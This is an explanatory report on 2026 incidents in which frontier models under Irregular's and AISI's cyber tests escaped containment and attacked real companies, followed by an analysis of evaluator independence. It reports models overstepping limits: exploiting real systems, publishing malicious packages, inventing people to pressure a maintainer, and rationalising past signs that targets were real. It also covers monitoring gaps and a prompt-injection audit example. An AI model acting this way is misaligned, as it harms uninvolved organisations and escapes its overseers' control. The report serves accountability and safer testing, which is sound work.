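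## What happened when Irregular's tests reached real companies?

Evaluators who get deep access to a powerful model also have to contain it. Between January and July 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet during tests run by Irregular and broke into real organisations' systems. These cases are separate from the Hugging Face attack, which started in OpenAI's own test environment, but early coverage sometimes treated them as one. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026), for instance, attributed every incident disclosed by then to Irregular.

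Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher at IBM, and Omer Nevo, who came from Google, founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Investors valued it at $450 million in September 2025. Its staff is small for a company that tests models for four of the largest developers. Globes reports about 35 employees, while The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, reprinted from the New York Times, reports roughly 45.

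### Why cyber tests run with safeguards off

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester invents a company, hides secret information (the flag) on one of its simulated machines, and asks the model to break in and retrieve it by any method. According to The Indian Express, Irregular sometimes sets an impossible task and scores the techniques the model tries. It then recommends safeguards to the developer.

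Like other pre-release tests, cyber tests need a model's safety filters turned off to show what the model could do for someone who got past them. The Claude models in Irregular's tests therefore ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, though they kept their safety training, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked what the models went on to do. That is plausible, but it also means Anthropic had removed one barrier and was relying on the test environment to provide another.

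Whether to give the model internet access is a separate choice. Real attackers look things up and download tools, so a test without a connection can understate what a model could do for them. Irregular's August 2026 post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, calls controlled access "at times critical" for realism. But Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) both say that the tests in question should have had no connection, and that the models were told in their instructions that they had none.

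### What the developers disclosed

| Developer | When it happened | When it became public | What the models reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2026 or later | 30 July | Three organisations |
| OpenAI | Not given | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | Early July | Early August | One website and its database |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | September | Not covered in the July account |
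| Google | May | 18 September | Three companies |

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began searching their records. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

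Four of the six runs hit the same organisation. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials from that company to get further into its systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 internet addresses and broke into one company's application.

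On 29 July, Irregular alerted OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had attacked a real website. The model had exploited what appeared to be a basic weakness and used credentials it found to operate the site. OpenAI says Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, but that the audit was still under way.

Meta also learned of its case from Irregular. In its first statement, carried by CTV News, Meta said only that a model had exploited a weakness in a third-party service, much as other companies' models had. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited a person who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the hacked company's internal systems. Meta later confirmed that the model had accessed information and altered a website's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

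Google's case preceded Meta's, but Google confirmed it only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* describes three runs. In one, Gemini cracked a password at a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In the other two, it searched for the name, found other companies' login details in public repositories, and used them. Google says Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real service. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Gemini retrieved no information.

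Google notified the three companies. It also notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. It didn't tell the public because it thought the intrusions had caused no harm. Yet an outsider had guessed a password and entered a company's system, and most companies would want to know about that even if nothing was missing. Other developers would have benefited from a warning, although Google may not have known in time to give one.

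Nobody has published a total number of victims. The developers' statements add up to at most nine organisations, if Anthropic's fourth case involved only one. The true number may be closer to five, because several models probably attacked the same domain. Neither figure includes the other systems that ran Mythos 5's package.

### How an invented name led to a real company

The scenario behind the name clash tested whether a model could help a dishonest employee at a medium-sized company access sensitive data. Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented company name isn't already in use, but this time they missed a little-known domain. The models received the name and the simulated target's internal addresses. In the vast majority of runs, they stayed inside the simulation.

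When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found a real company of the same name online and attacked that one instead. Its instructions did not limit where it could look for the flag. It was also told that it had no internet access, which made the problem worse because a model operating on that assumption will treat any website it finds as part of the exercise.

Irregular could have avoided the clash by registering the domain itself. It could also have used an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, although that might have made the exercise look less realistic. Avoiding the clash would have prevented only some of the intrusions. Anthropic's three incidents came from different scenarios, and all of them involved the open connection, but Anthropic reports a name clash in only one.

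It is less clear why the connection was open. Anthropic attributes it to a misconfiguration in one part of its account and to a misunderstanding between the two companies in another. In November Lahav told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured for these tests, according to EconoTimes. Irregular runs some tests with internet access and some without. Each company may have assumed that the other had checked which kind these were, which would be consistent with all three statements.

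The models responded differently from one another to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real but carried on, twice reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that it was not on the real internet, partly because the computer's calendar showed 2026. The research model stopped by itself, but only after it had broken in.

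In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. It found no sign that a model had pursued a goal of its own. Its later assessment was harsher and described biased reasoning and reckless behaviour. The two judgments are compatible, because Irregular's environment explains how the models could reach real companies but not why one of them kept attacking after it had recognised its mistake. Irregular says the case reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because most frontier models could easily exploit the target. That may be true of the models' skill, but it ignores that they stopped at different points.

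The incidents also don't show that the models have exceptional hacking skills. According to Anthropic, the models got in through weak passwords and similar basic flaws. That doesn't fit the view of Andrew Schoka, who runs an AI security start-up and told the New York Times that such hacks normally come from state-backed groups with months to plan.

### Why nobody noticed for months

Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours for an engagement. In that time it runs thousands of simulations or more, using the model due for release and at least one other model for comparison. It reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

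Reading every record would be impractical at that pace. If an engagement produced 3,000 records and a person could check each in ten minutes, which is optimistic for a run of several hundred turns, checking them all would take 500 hours, or about 11 hours for each of the 45 employees.

Reading a random sample doesn't help much either. If 1 run in 10,000 contains an incident, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains at least one is

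1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%.

A reviewer who read the complete records of 1,000 runs would therefore find nothing about nine times out of ten, and might wrongly conclude that the environment was sealed. The sample would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of including an incident. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every incident. If he misses half, the chance of finding one in 1,000 runs falls to about 5 per cent.

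Irregular explains why he might well miss them. The records of a hacking test are full of attacks, and existing monitoring tools flag most of the permitted ones. Commercial guardrails also raise false alarms, but the problem is extreme here because the monitor has to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones that may look identical except for their targets.

Testers could have found the open connection without reading the records, though. In a test meant to have no internet access, any successful connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the model does with it. A tester can try to make such a connection before the first run and set an alarm for any that occur later. Anthropic lists both kinds of check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called this a matter of "basic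 control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular's account of how hard monitoring is applies much better to tests that deliberately allow internet access.

The reported rate also depends on which runs Irregular counted. If the scenario with the real company's name made up 1 per cent of all advanced simulations, and every incident occurred in it, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1 in 100 for that scenario. A sample of about 300 of its runs would then have a 95 per cent chance of including an incident. Sampling each scenario separately would work much better than sampling from all the simulations together.

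The developers' statements describe at least twelve runs in which a model attacked a real target. For the rate to be below 1 in 10,000, Irregular must have run more than 120,000 advanced simulations. That is possible for a company that runs thousands at a time, but it has not published a total to check the claim against.

### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular published its post on 14 August, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), a critical article that draws on interviews by the news outlet The Record. Irregular attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario and says the customers' later disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". It admits its staff missed the name clash and thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind.

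Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of "marketing spin" and of wording that made several compromises sound like one. Much of this criticism is fair. Irregular's post doesn't give the number of intrusions or affected organisations, and its only date is that of Anthropic's disclosure. Its claim about a single scenario is hard to reconcile with the three Anthropic reported. One fault in the environment may well have caused all the cases, and knowing that helps anyone repairing it. But someone whose database a model entered needs to know about the intrusion, not how many configuration errors caused it.

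Irregular also says it has no evidence that any customer's systems were breached. Its customers are the AI developers, so this statement doesn't cover the companies that the models attacked. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular argues that the incidents show the need for rigorous testing, which is the service it sells.

Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" before publishing its post. Google had not commented publicly by then, although Irregular says it told every affected developer in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Anyone who read the post in August would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only developers affected.

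The remedies are also difficult to check. Irregular disabled the affected test, reviewed its logs, and promised more manual review and an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It announced no outside review and no measure that would show customers whether these steps had worked. Irregular had reasons to withhold details. Its audit was unfinished, its customers have a say over their own disclosures, and naming the attacked companies could expose them to further attacks. It could still have published a count without naming anyone.

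### The British institute's tests that summer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar failure in the same month and described it in much more detail. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. Both organisations had switched off the developers' classifiers, but only AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so that its agents could download tools.

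| | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Total runs | Not given | 122 |
| Runs that went out of bounds | Fewer than 1 in 10,000, no count | 10, with 19 separate actions |
| Models responsible | Not named | Mythos 5 in nine runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one |
| Dates of the activity | Not given | 25 to 28 July 2026 |
| How it came to light | A customer's review | AISI's own security monitoring |
| Outside review | None announced | Planned with METR |

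Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five. At AISI's overall rate, a random sample of about 35 runs would have a 95 per cent chance of including an incident. AISI is reporting on one badly affected test and Irregular on a large body of work, so the gap between their rates doesn't mean that AISI's environment was hundreds of times more dangerous.

The behaviour at AISI was in some ways worse. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a real maintainer to accept the code, but he refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, whereas some of the models in Irregular's tests did get into real companies' data.

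On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. At Irregular, six months or more passed between Anthropic's January case and the discovery of the problem. But AISI was somewhat lucky that the agent drew attention by using Tor, since AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

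AISI's experience also weakens the case for one of Anthropic's proposed remedies. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't. But it didn't explain how they could use the internet, and in a number of runs an error in the prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Some agents went out of bounds even with the correct instructions, so although clearer instructions are worth having, a tester can't depend on them to contain a model.

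AISI doesn't sell tests, so it could admit mistakes without the same risk of losing customers. But it does need developers' goodwill to get their models, and readers can't verify its counts either. Still, its report shows that a tester can publish the number of runs, the dates and the models involved within a week without identifying the victims.

### Divided responsibility and a shared supplier

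Anthropic wrote the prompt that denied internet access, but the environment Irregular supplied allowed it. Both companies could have tested the connection or reviewed the records more thoroughly. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is a sensible way to get them done. That approach doesn't settle who should have checked, and neither company has published the terms of their contract.

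A fault in an evaluator's configuration may also come to light months after a test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that buyers ask whether the evaluator could tell a customer if its runs had used the faulty configuration. To answer, the evaluator would need to have recorded the version and settings behind every run. Ordinary deployers need records too. If the manufacturer hires a firm to attack its purchasing agent, the manufacturer should confirm that the test copy can't pay real suppliers, and record how it confirmed this.

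Four competing developers used the same evaluator, so one fault affected all of them. The warning also spread quickly because they shared an evaluator. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. If each developer had used a different evaluator, fewer would have shared the fault, but each might have had to discover its own.

Gemini's runs were a missed chance to stop this earlier. Google says the model recognised in May that it had reached real companies and stopped, but Irregular says it didn't alert the developers until late July. By then a Meta model had changed a real website's database. A model that stops prevents some damage in its own run, but the next run is no safer unless the model also alerts a person or software detects why it stopped.

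Lahav told Bloomberg that time pressure was part of the cause. A turnaround of 48 to 72 hours leaves little time to study surprising results. But the fault lasted across many engagements, and checking a connection should take minutes. AISI, which has no commercial customers to hurry it, also lacked suitable monitoring. It says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The case is some evidence that haste makes testing less safe, but not enough to blame commercial testing in particular.

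It is also unclear whether Irregular's findings about the models' abilities were wrong. A run that attacked a real company isn't a valid result for the simulated one, but twelve such runs among many thousands would hardly change an average. A greater worry is that the environments may have contained other errors that distorted results without causing real break-ins, so nobody had a reason to look for them.

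### What has changed since

By 7 August Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests and didn't plan to restore it until it had a new way to contain them, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. This is the strongest remedy anyone has reported, and Irregular didn't mention it in its post. Irregular believes that some attacks can't be simulated realistically without a connection, so the cutoff also limits its testing.

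Irregular's customers appear to have stayed. OpenAI and Anthropic said in August that they would continue to work with it. Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said in Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that Google had worked with its testing partner on changes to the tests. Meta promised a full retrospective and reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity, but doesn't seem to have said whether it will use Irregular again. The customers may have stayed because they trust the fixes or because they lack alternatives.

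Anthropic has promised to check its suppliers more closely, and OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees on internet access, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations around 1 October. By then it had tightened its network controls, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

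No regulator appears to have acted publicly against Irregular. In early August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests with safeguards reduced or switched off. It advises testers to limit an agent's permissions, use credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns them not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

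Irregular promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, and OpenAI agreed to contribute. On 3 November, nearly three months after the promise, the paper had no publication date.

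## Can an evaluator be independent of the company that pays it?

Irregular waited for its customers to comment before it published its account of the summer's incidents, and those customers appear to have stayed with it. That doesn't prove the account was biased, but readers who have to take an evaluator's word need to know what it could lose by displeasing the company it assesses, whether that is a fee or something worth more.

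### Five kinds of dependence

An evaluator can depend on a company for fees or for access to future models. The company may own the evaluator, or the evaluator's staff may also hold roles at the company. The evaluator may also use the same technology as the system it tests. The table gives hypothetical examples of how each tie could distort an assessment.

| Tie | What the evaluator tests | What it finds | What it publishes |
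|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Questions the client wants answered | Doubtful cases go the client's way | Milder wording, to win the next contract |
| Future access | Nothing the developer would call hostile | Less, because it accepts a short trial | No finding that might cost it an invitation |
| Ownership | Rivals' products harder than its owner's | Fewer faults in products its colleagues built | Only what suits the owner's sales |
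| Personal roles | Whatever an influential person favours | Less, because he trusts people he knows | Gentler criticism of a future employer |
| Shared technology | Attacks its own model can think of | The same blind spots as the agent | An honest report that is wrong |

Shared technology needs no bad motive, so rules about money do nothing to prevent it.

Evaluation standards such as AEF-1 already forbid pay that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues don't think that is enough, because an auditor on a fixed fee can still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They also want audit firms to avoid relying on one client for a material share of revenue, a threshold that other professions typically set at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. They suspect frontier auditors will struggle to stay below it because there are so few developers. Gray Swan, for example, gets most of its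 revenue from leading developers, and Forbes lists six as customers. If that share were 51 per cent and all six paid the same, each would supply 8.5 per cent of revenue. Their contracts are probably unequal, so the largest customer may well supply more than 10 per cent.

The need for access can influence even an evaluator that takes no money. A non-profit or government institute that annoys a developer may lose access to the developer's next model, which gives it a reason to leave out awkward findings. SecureBio is in a similar position with Anthropic, which must approve SecureBio's current review before publication and may then give it more access. Nothing suggests that SecureBio has softened its findings, but a reader would have difficulty telling if it had.

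### What Enron paid its auditor

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States. It audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after keeping large liabilities off its books. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to a report by the U.S. Senate (2002). As part of the consulting, Andersen helped design the off-the-books deals. An Andersen auditor who objected to them would have had to criticise the firm's consultants and risk losing a client that paid it about $1 million a week.

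Enron's board reviewed Andersen's independence every year and never saw a problem. When a senator asked, the chairman of its audit committee said he had never known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, and that one who did "would not last very long".

Andersen's staff did have doubts. At a meeting in February 2001 they discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's finance chief, who was earning money from one of the partnerships behind the deals. They also estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided they could manage the risks (Fox News, 2015). The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work.

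That the fees caused Andersen's failure is harder to establish. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times in January 2002 that there wasn't enough information to say whether the fees had influenced Andersen's judgment. Bass's removal makes it more likely that they did, since Andersen gave a client a say over who checked its accounts. But one scandal can't show how often auditors give in to clients, because audits that go well don't lead to hearings.

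Some of this applies to AI. Gray Swan sells both tests and guardrails, much as Andersen sold both audits and advice. Evaluators who charge nothing for advice can also end up checking their own work. The British institute spent months helping OpenAI improve ChatGPT Agent's safeguards and then, by OpenAI's account, judged them substantially stronger. Its staff were probably right, but they were partly assessing the results of their own suggestions. OpenAI also often approves individual members of its assessors' teams, which gives it a milder version of the power Enron used against Bass.

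Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, could inspect the company's books and was supposed to judge them against accounting rules. AI evaluators have no comparable rules and usually see far less, so one who misses a problem may simply have lacked the access to find it. In that case, changing who pays would help less than it might have at Enron.

### The Gujarat experiment

Unlike the Enron case, an experiment with factories in India can show what happens under a different system of payment. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the pollution regulator in Gujarat. The most polluting plants there had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions.

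Under the existing rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their certificate if they filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably inventing readings.

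The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- They paid auditors 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever the readings showed.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
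- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. Many of these readings were just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about excess pollution. Their pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved most.

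Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the plants got them all at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. If a plant can still choose its auditor, checks do little to stop lenient auditors from attracting business. If nobody checks, the auditor can take both the higher pay from the pool and a bribe from the plant. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

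They warn that the results may not apply to other industries. The main obstacle to applying them to frontier AI is that the audits in Gujarat were compulsory, and the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. A frontier developer that dislikes a randomly chosen evaluator can usually refuse it access.

Repeat checks would be difficult as well. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 range from 0.5 to 63 per cent, depending on the test. It would be unfair to dock an evaluator's pay for disagreeing with another unless both used the same procedure. There are also few evaluators to assign. In Gujarat, between 34 and 42 audit firms took part each year, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that all the specialised organisations for frontier AI employ only a few hundred people on this work.

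The method would suit deployers better. If twenty manufacturers with similar purchasing agents set up a common fund, it could assign their testers at random and have a second firm repeat one test in five on the same version of the agent. Auditors report more truthfully when the company they audit doesn't choose and pay them and someone checks their work. That general lesson probably holds for AI, though the figure of 80 per cent doesn't apply.

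### When a tester gets a new owner

Promptfoo makes software that attacks a company's agent, lists the weaknesses it finds and suggests fixes. It works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run agents, once the purchase was final. Sacra, a research service for investors, has since described the acquisition as complete, without giving a closing date.

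The change of owner affects many buyers. More than a quarter of the Fortune 500 and over 350,000 developers use Promptfoo, according to the companies' own figures, repeated in TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier*. The effect on the manufacturer would depend on how it built its purchasing agent. If the agent runs on an OpenAI model inside Frontier, a Promptfoo test is now a supplier's check of its own product. If the agent runs on Claude, the tester belongs to a competitor of the model's developer. Sacra expects some customers who use several developers' models to switch to a more neutral supplier.

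OpenAI promised to keep Promptfoo open source and continue supporting its customers, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. The open code gives some protection, because anyone can read it and run the same tests on two models. But Sacra says trained models write many of the attacks, and reading the code won't reveal why such a model attacks one agent more effectively than another. OpenAI could also introduce a bias unintentionally by spending less on attacks that make its own platform look bad, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

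Large security vendors have bought other testing firms. Check Point acquired Lakera, Cisco built its AI Defense product around Robust Intelligence, and SentinelOne announced an agreement to buy Prompt Security. None of these buyers competes with OpenAI or Anthropic to build frontier models, so they have less reason to favour one model over another. But they sell testing and runtime protection together, so like Gray Swan they have a reason to prefer faults that their own products can fix.

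A tester owned by a large vendor may be more independent of any one AI developer, since a vendor as large as Cisco could lose a single customer without much harm. But Sacra thinks many businesses will get AI security from a vendor they already use instead of comparing products. If so, the tester has less need to prove that it finds anything. Each acquisition also leaves buyers with fewer separate firms to ask for a second opinion.

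### Kolter's roles at Gray Swan and OpenAI

When Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, OpenAI disclosed that he was also chief technical adviser to Gray Swan. The following month he became chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (Fortune, 2024). The committee had four members in November 2025 and can stop a release it considers unsafe (Fortune, 2025). Datadog's 2025 speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*, lists both roles. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation still named him as the committee's chair.

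OpenAI is one of Gray Swan's customers, so when the committee decides whether a model is safe enough to release, its evidence may include tests by a company that the committee's chair co-founded and advises. He might trust those tests more than an outsider would, or he might see their weaknesses sooner. Gray Swan's staff might hesitate to embarrass OpenAI. Its other customers might worry that information about their unreleased models could reach a director of a competitor.

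No public evidence shows that any of this has happened. Gray Swan has published results unfavorable to OpenAI, including those from its 2025 challenge, in which all four Claude models had lower attack success rates than any of OpenAI's reasoning models. Kolter has also supported outside scrutiny. *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (The Bradford Era, 2024) quotes him as saying, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing." Few other people could bring as much knowledge of attacks to a company's board.

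His two roles are still a good reason to have a recusal rule, which says when a member must step aside. Neither company appears to have published one that covers Gray Swan. Such a rule might require him to leave meetings about Gray Swan's contract or findings, and bar him from seeing its confidential work for OpenAI's competitors. Sam Altman left the same committee in 2024, apparently because of concerns about conflicts of interest.

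Public employees can have conflicting roles too. The OpenAI Foundation has also appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the safety committee, and described him as working at CAISI, the American government centre that tests OpenAI's models. The centre doesn't depend on OpenAI for its budget, but it would need a similar rule while he holds both positions.

### An auditor built on the same model

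Even with no conflicting roles, an auditor's tools can make it less independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, proposed in September that audits of agents should report a grade from 0 to 3 for each of three things:

- who controls and pays the auditor
- how much technology the auditor and the agent share, including the model, tools, guardrails and hosting
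- how easily someone could have altered the evidence unnoticed

The overall grade is the lowest of the individual grades, because one weak point is enough to undermine an audit. An auditor that won't disclose which model it uses can score at most 1 for technology.

Their example is close to the manufacturer's case. An agent matches invoices with orders and flags any discrepancies. An attacker hides an instruction in a supplier's note, which causes the agent to omit a warning. The company's internal auditors then recheck the work with a second agent, built on the same model and connected to the same tools. The note will probably deceive the second agent too. The audit gets an overall grade of 0, however careful the auditors are.

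Adding more agents of the same kind hardly helps. Let γ be the probability that a shared weakness makes every reviewer miss a fault, and q the probability that a reviewer misses it for some separate reason. With k reviewers, counting the original agent as one, the probability that everyone misses it is

γ + (1 − γ)q^k.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that one agent misses 10 per cent of faults and that nine-tenths of those misses come from shared weaknesses, so the shared miss rate, γ, is 9 per cent. A hundred such agents together would still miss 9 per cent of faults. Two fully independent reviewers who each miss 10 per cent would both miss only 1 per cent.

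They also calculate how often an audit would catch and report a hidden instruction that the agent had missed:

| Auditor | Caught and reported |
|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family as the agent | 5.9% |
| Outside firm, same model family as the agent | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology and tamper-evident records | 51.6% |

On these assumptions, changing the technology improves the audit far more than changing who pays. But Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed, rather than measured, both the share of common misses and the probability that internal auditors report what they find. Under other values they consider plausible, the 5.9 per cent figure could be anywhere from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent.

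The test of Perplexity's browser guard was more encouraging, because models could often detect attacks that had worked on them while they were doing other tasks. A second agent on the same model may therefore be more useful if it looks for attacks instead of repeating the first agent's work. However, the attackers in that test weren't trying to deceive a checker.

Using a different developer's model doesn't guarantee independence either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges. They recommend fixed rules for the most important checks. For example, a persuasive note can't change the result of a simple program that compares the account number on an invoice with the one on file.

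The investigators of the Hugging Face attack disclosed that their AI assistants ran on the same model as some of the attacking agents. Any evaluator could at least state which models it used, which would be at least as easy as disclosing most fees or contracts.

### Other ways to choose and pay evaluators

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to publish their financial ties and the terms on which they work, and cite research suggesting that this may improve audits that clients pay for. But disclosure only helps if somebody acts on it. Enron's audit committee had a summary of Andersen's fees in May 2000 and did nothing about them.

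Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight between an evaluator and a company it assesses. They address personal ties, but they would exclude many of the few people who know how to do the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of a developer do narrow technical jobs on an audit but not lead it. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the developer and have everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. Former employees can't always sell their shares quickly, because many developers are private companies.

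Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, also propose requiring developers to change evaluators after a set period, as listed companies in the United Kingdom must do with their auditors. Gujarat's old system suggests that this is not enough on its own. It had a three-year limit, but false reports were still common, perhaps because the next auditor also needed to please the plant.

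Random assignment removes the developer's power to choose its evaluator. It could work even with few evaluators if an independent body listed those with the right skills and picked one at random. With only three qualified biosecurity teams, for instance, a developer still couldn't be sure of getting the most lenient one. But someone would have to guarantee the chosen team proper access, or the developer could punish a strict evaluator by limiting its access.

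A pooled levy stops an evaluator's income from depending on the developer it evaluates. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They estimate that each company would contribute $10 million to $50 million, presumably each year. Five companies would then provide $50 million to $250 million, or 5 to 25 times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre. The estimate appears to use total capital spending, not just spending on general-purpose AI, so the real sum could be smaller. A developer that rents its computers instead of building data centres might also pay very little.

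Control of the fund matters as much as its size. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run it, but suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, set it up and provide the first money. If contributions stay voluntary, the developers could still threaten to withdraw together, so the fund would protect evaluators better from one offended client than from the whole industry.

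Insurers have a stronger reason to want accurate results, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they care mainly about losses they have agreed to cover, so they might neglect a disaster too large for any policy. An evaluator paid by the businesses that use a model also has a reason to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues mention a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by those companies had more business at stake. However, each buyer of an AI model would prefer to let others pay for the test, and no buyer can compel a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

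Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way of paying evaluators, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They wanted progress by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since let in more outside evaluators, but the companies still chose which ones.

Many of the people who call for more audits could benefit from them. Of the 48 authors on the paper by Brundage and colleagues, 14 work at METR, Apollo, Transluce, the auditing institute AVERI, the AI Underwriting Company or the testing company UL Solutions. Each of these organizations assesses AI, could do so, or sells related services. Alejandro Tlaie, who helped propose the pooled fund, works at SaferAI, which rates developers' safety frameworks. These interests are a reason to check their claims about how much auditing the world needs. They don't explain the independence rules well, because auditors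 would lose clients and consulting work under some of them. Still, such rules might hurt established consultancies more than small non-profits.

### The case for commercial evaluators

Supporters of commercial testing can point to its speed and scale. Irregular often finishes an engagement within 72 hours, and Gray Swan's 2025 challenge produced about 1.8 million attacks. Few donors or governments would pay for that much testing of every new model. Banning developers from paying for tests, without another source of money, would probably reduce testing rather than improve it.

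Developers want speed partly for their own convenience, though. A fund or an insurer might pay for a slower test that finds more. It could hire the same commercial evaluators, since they don't have to be paid by the company they test.

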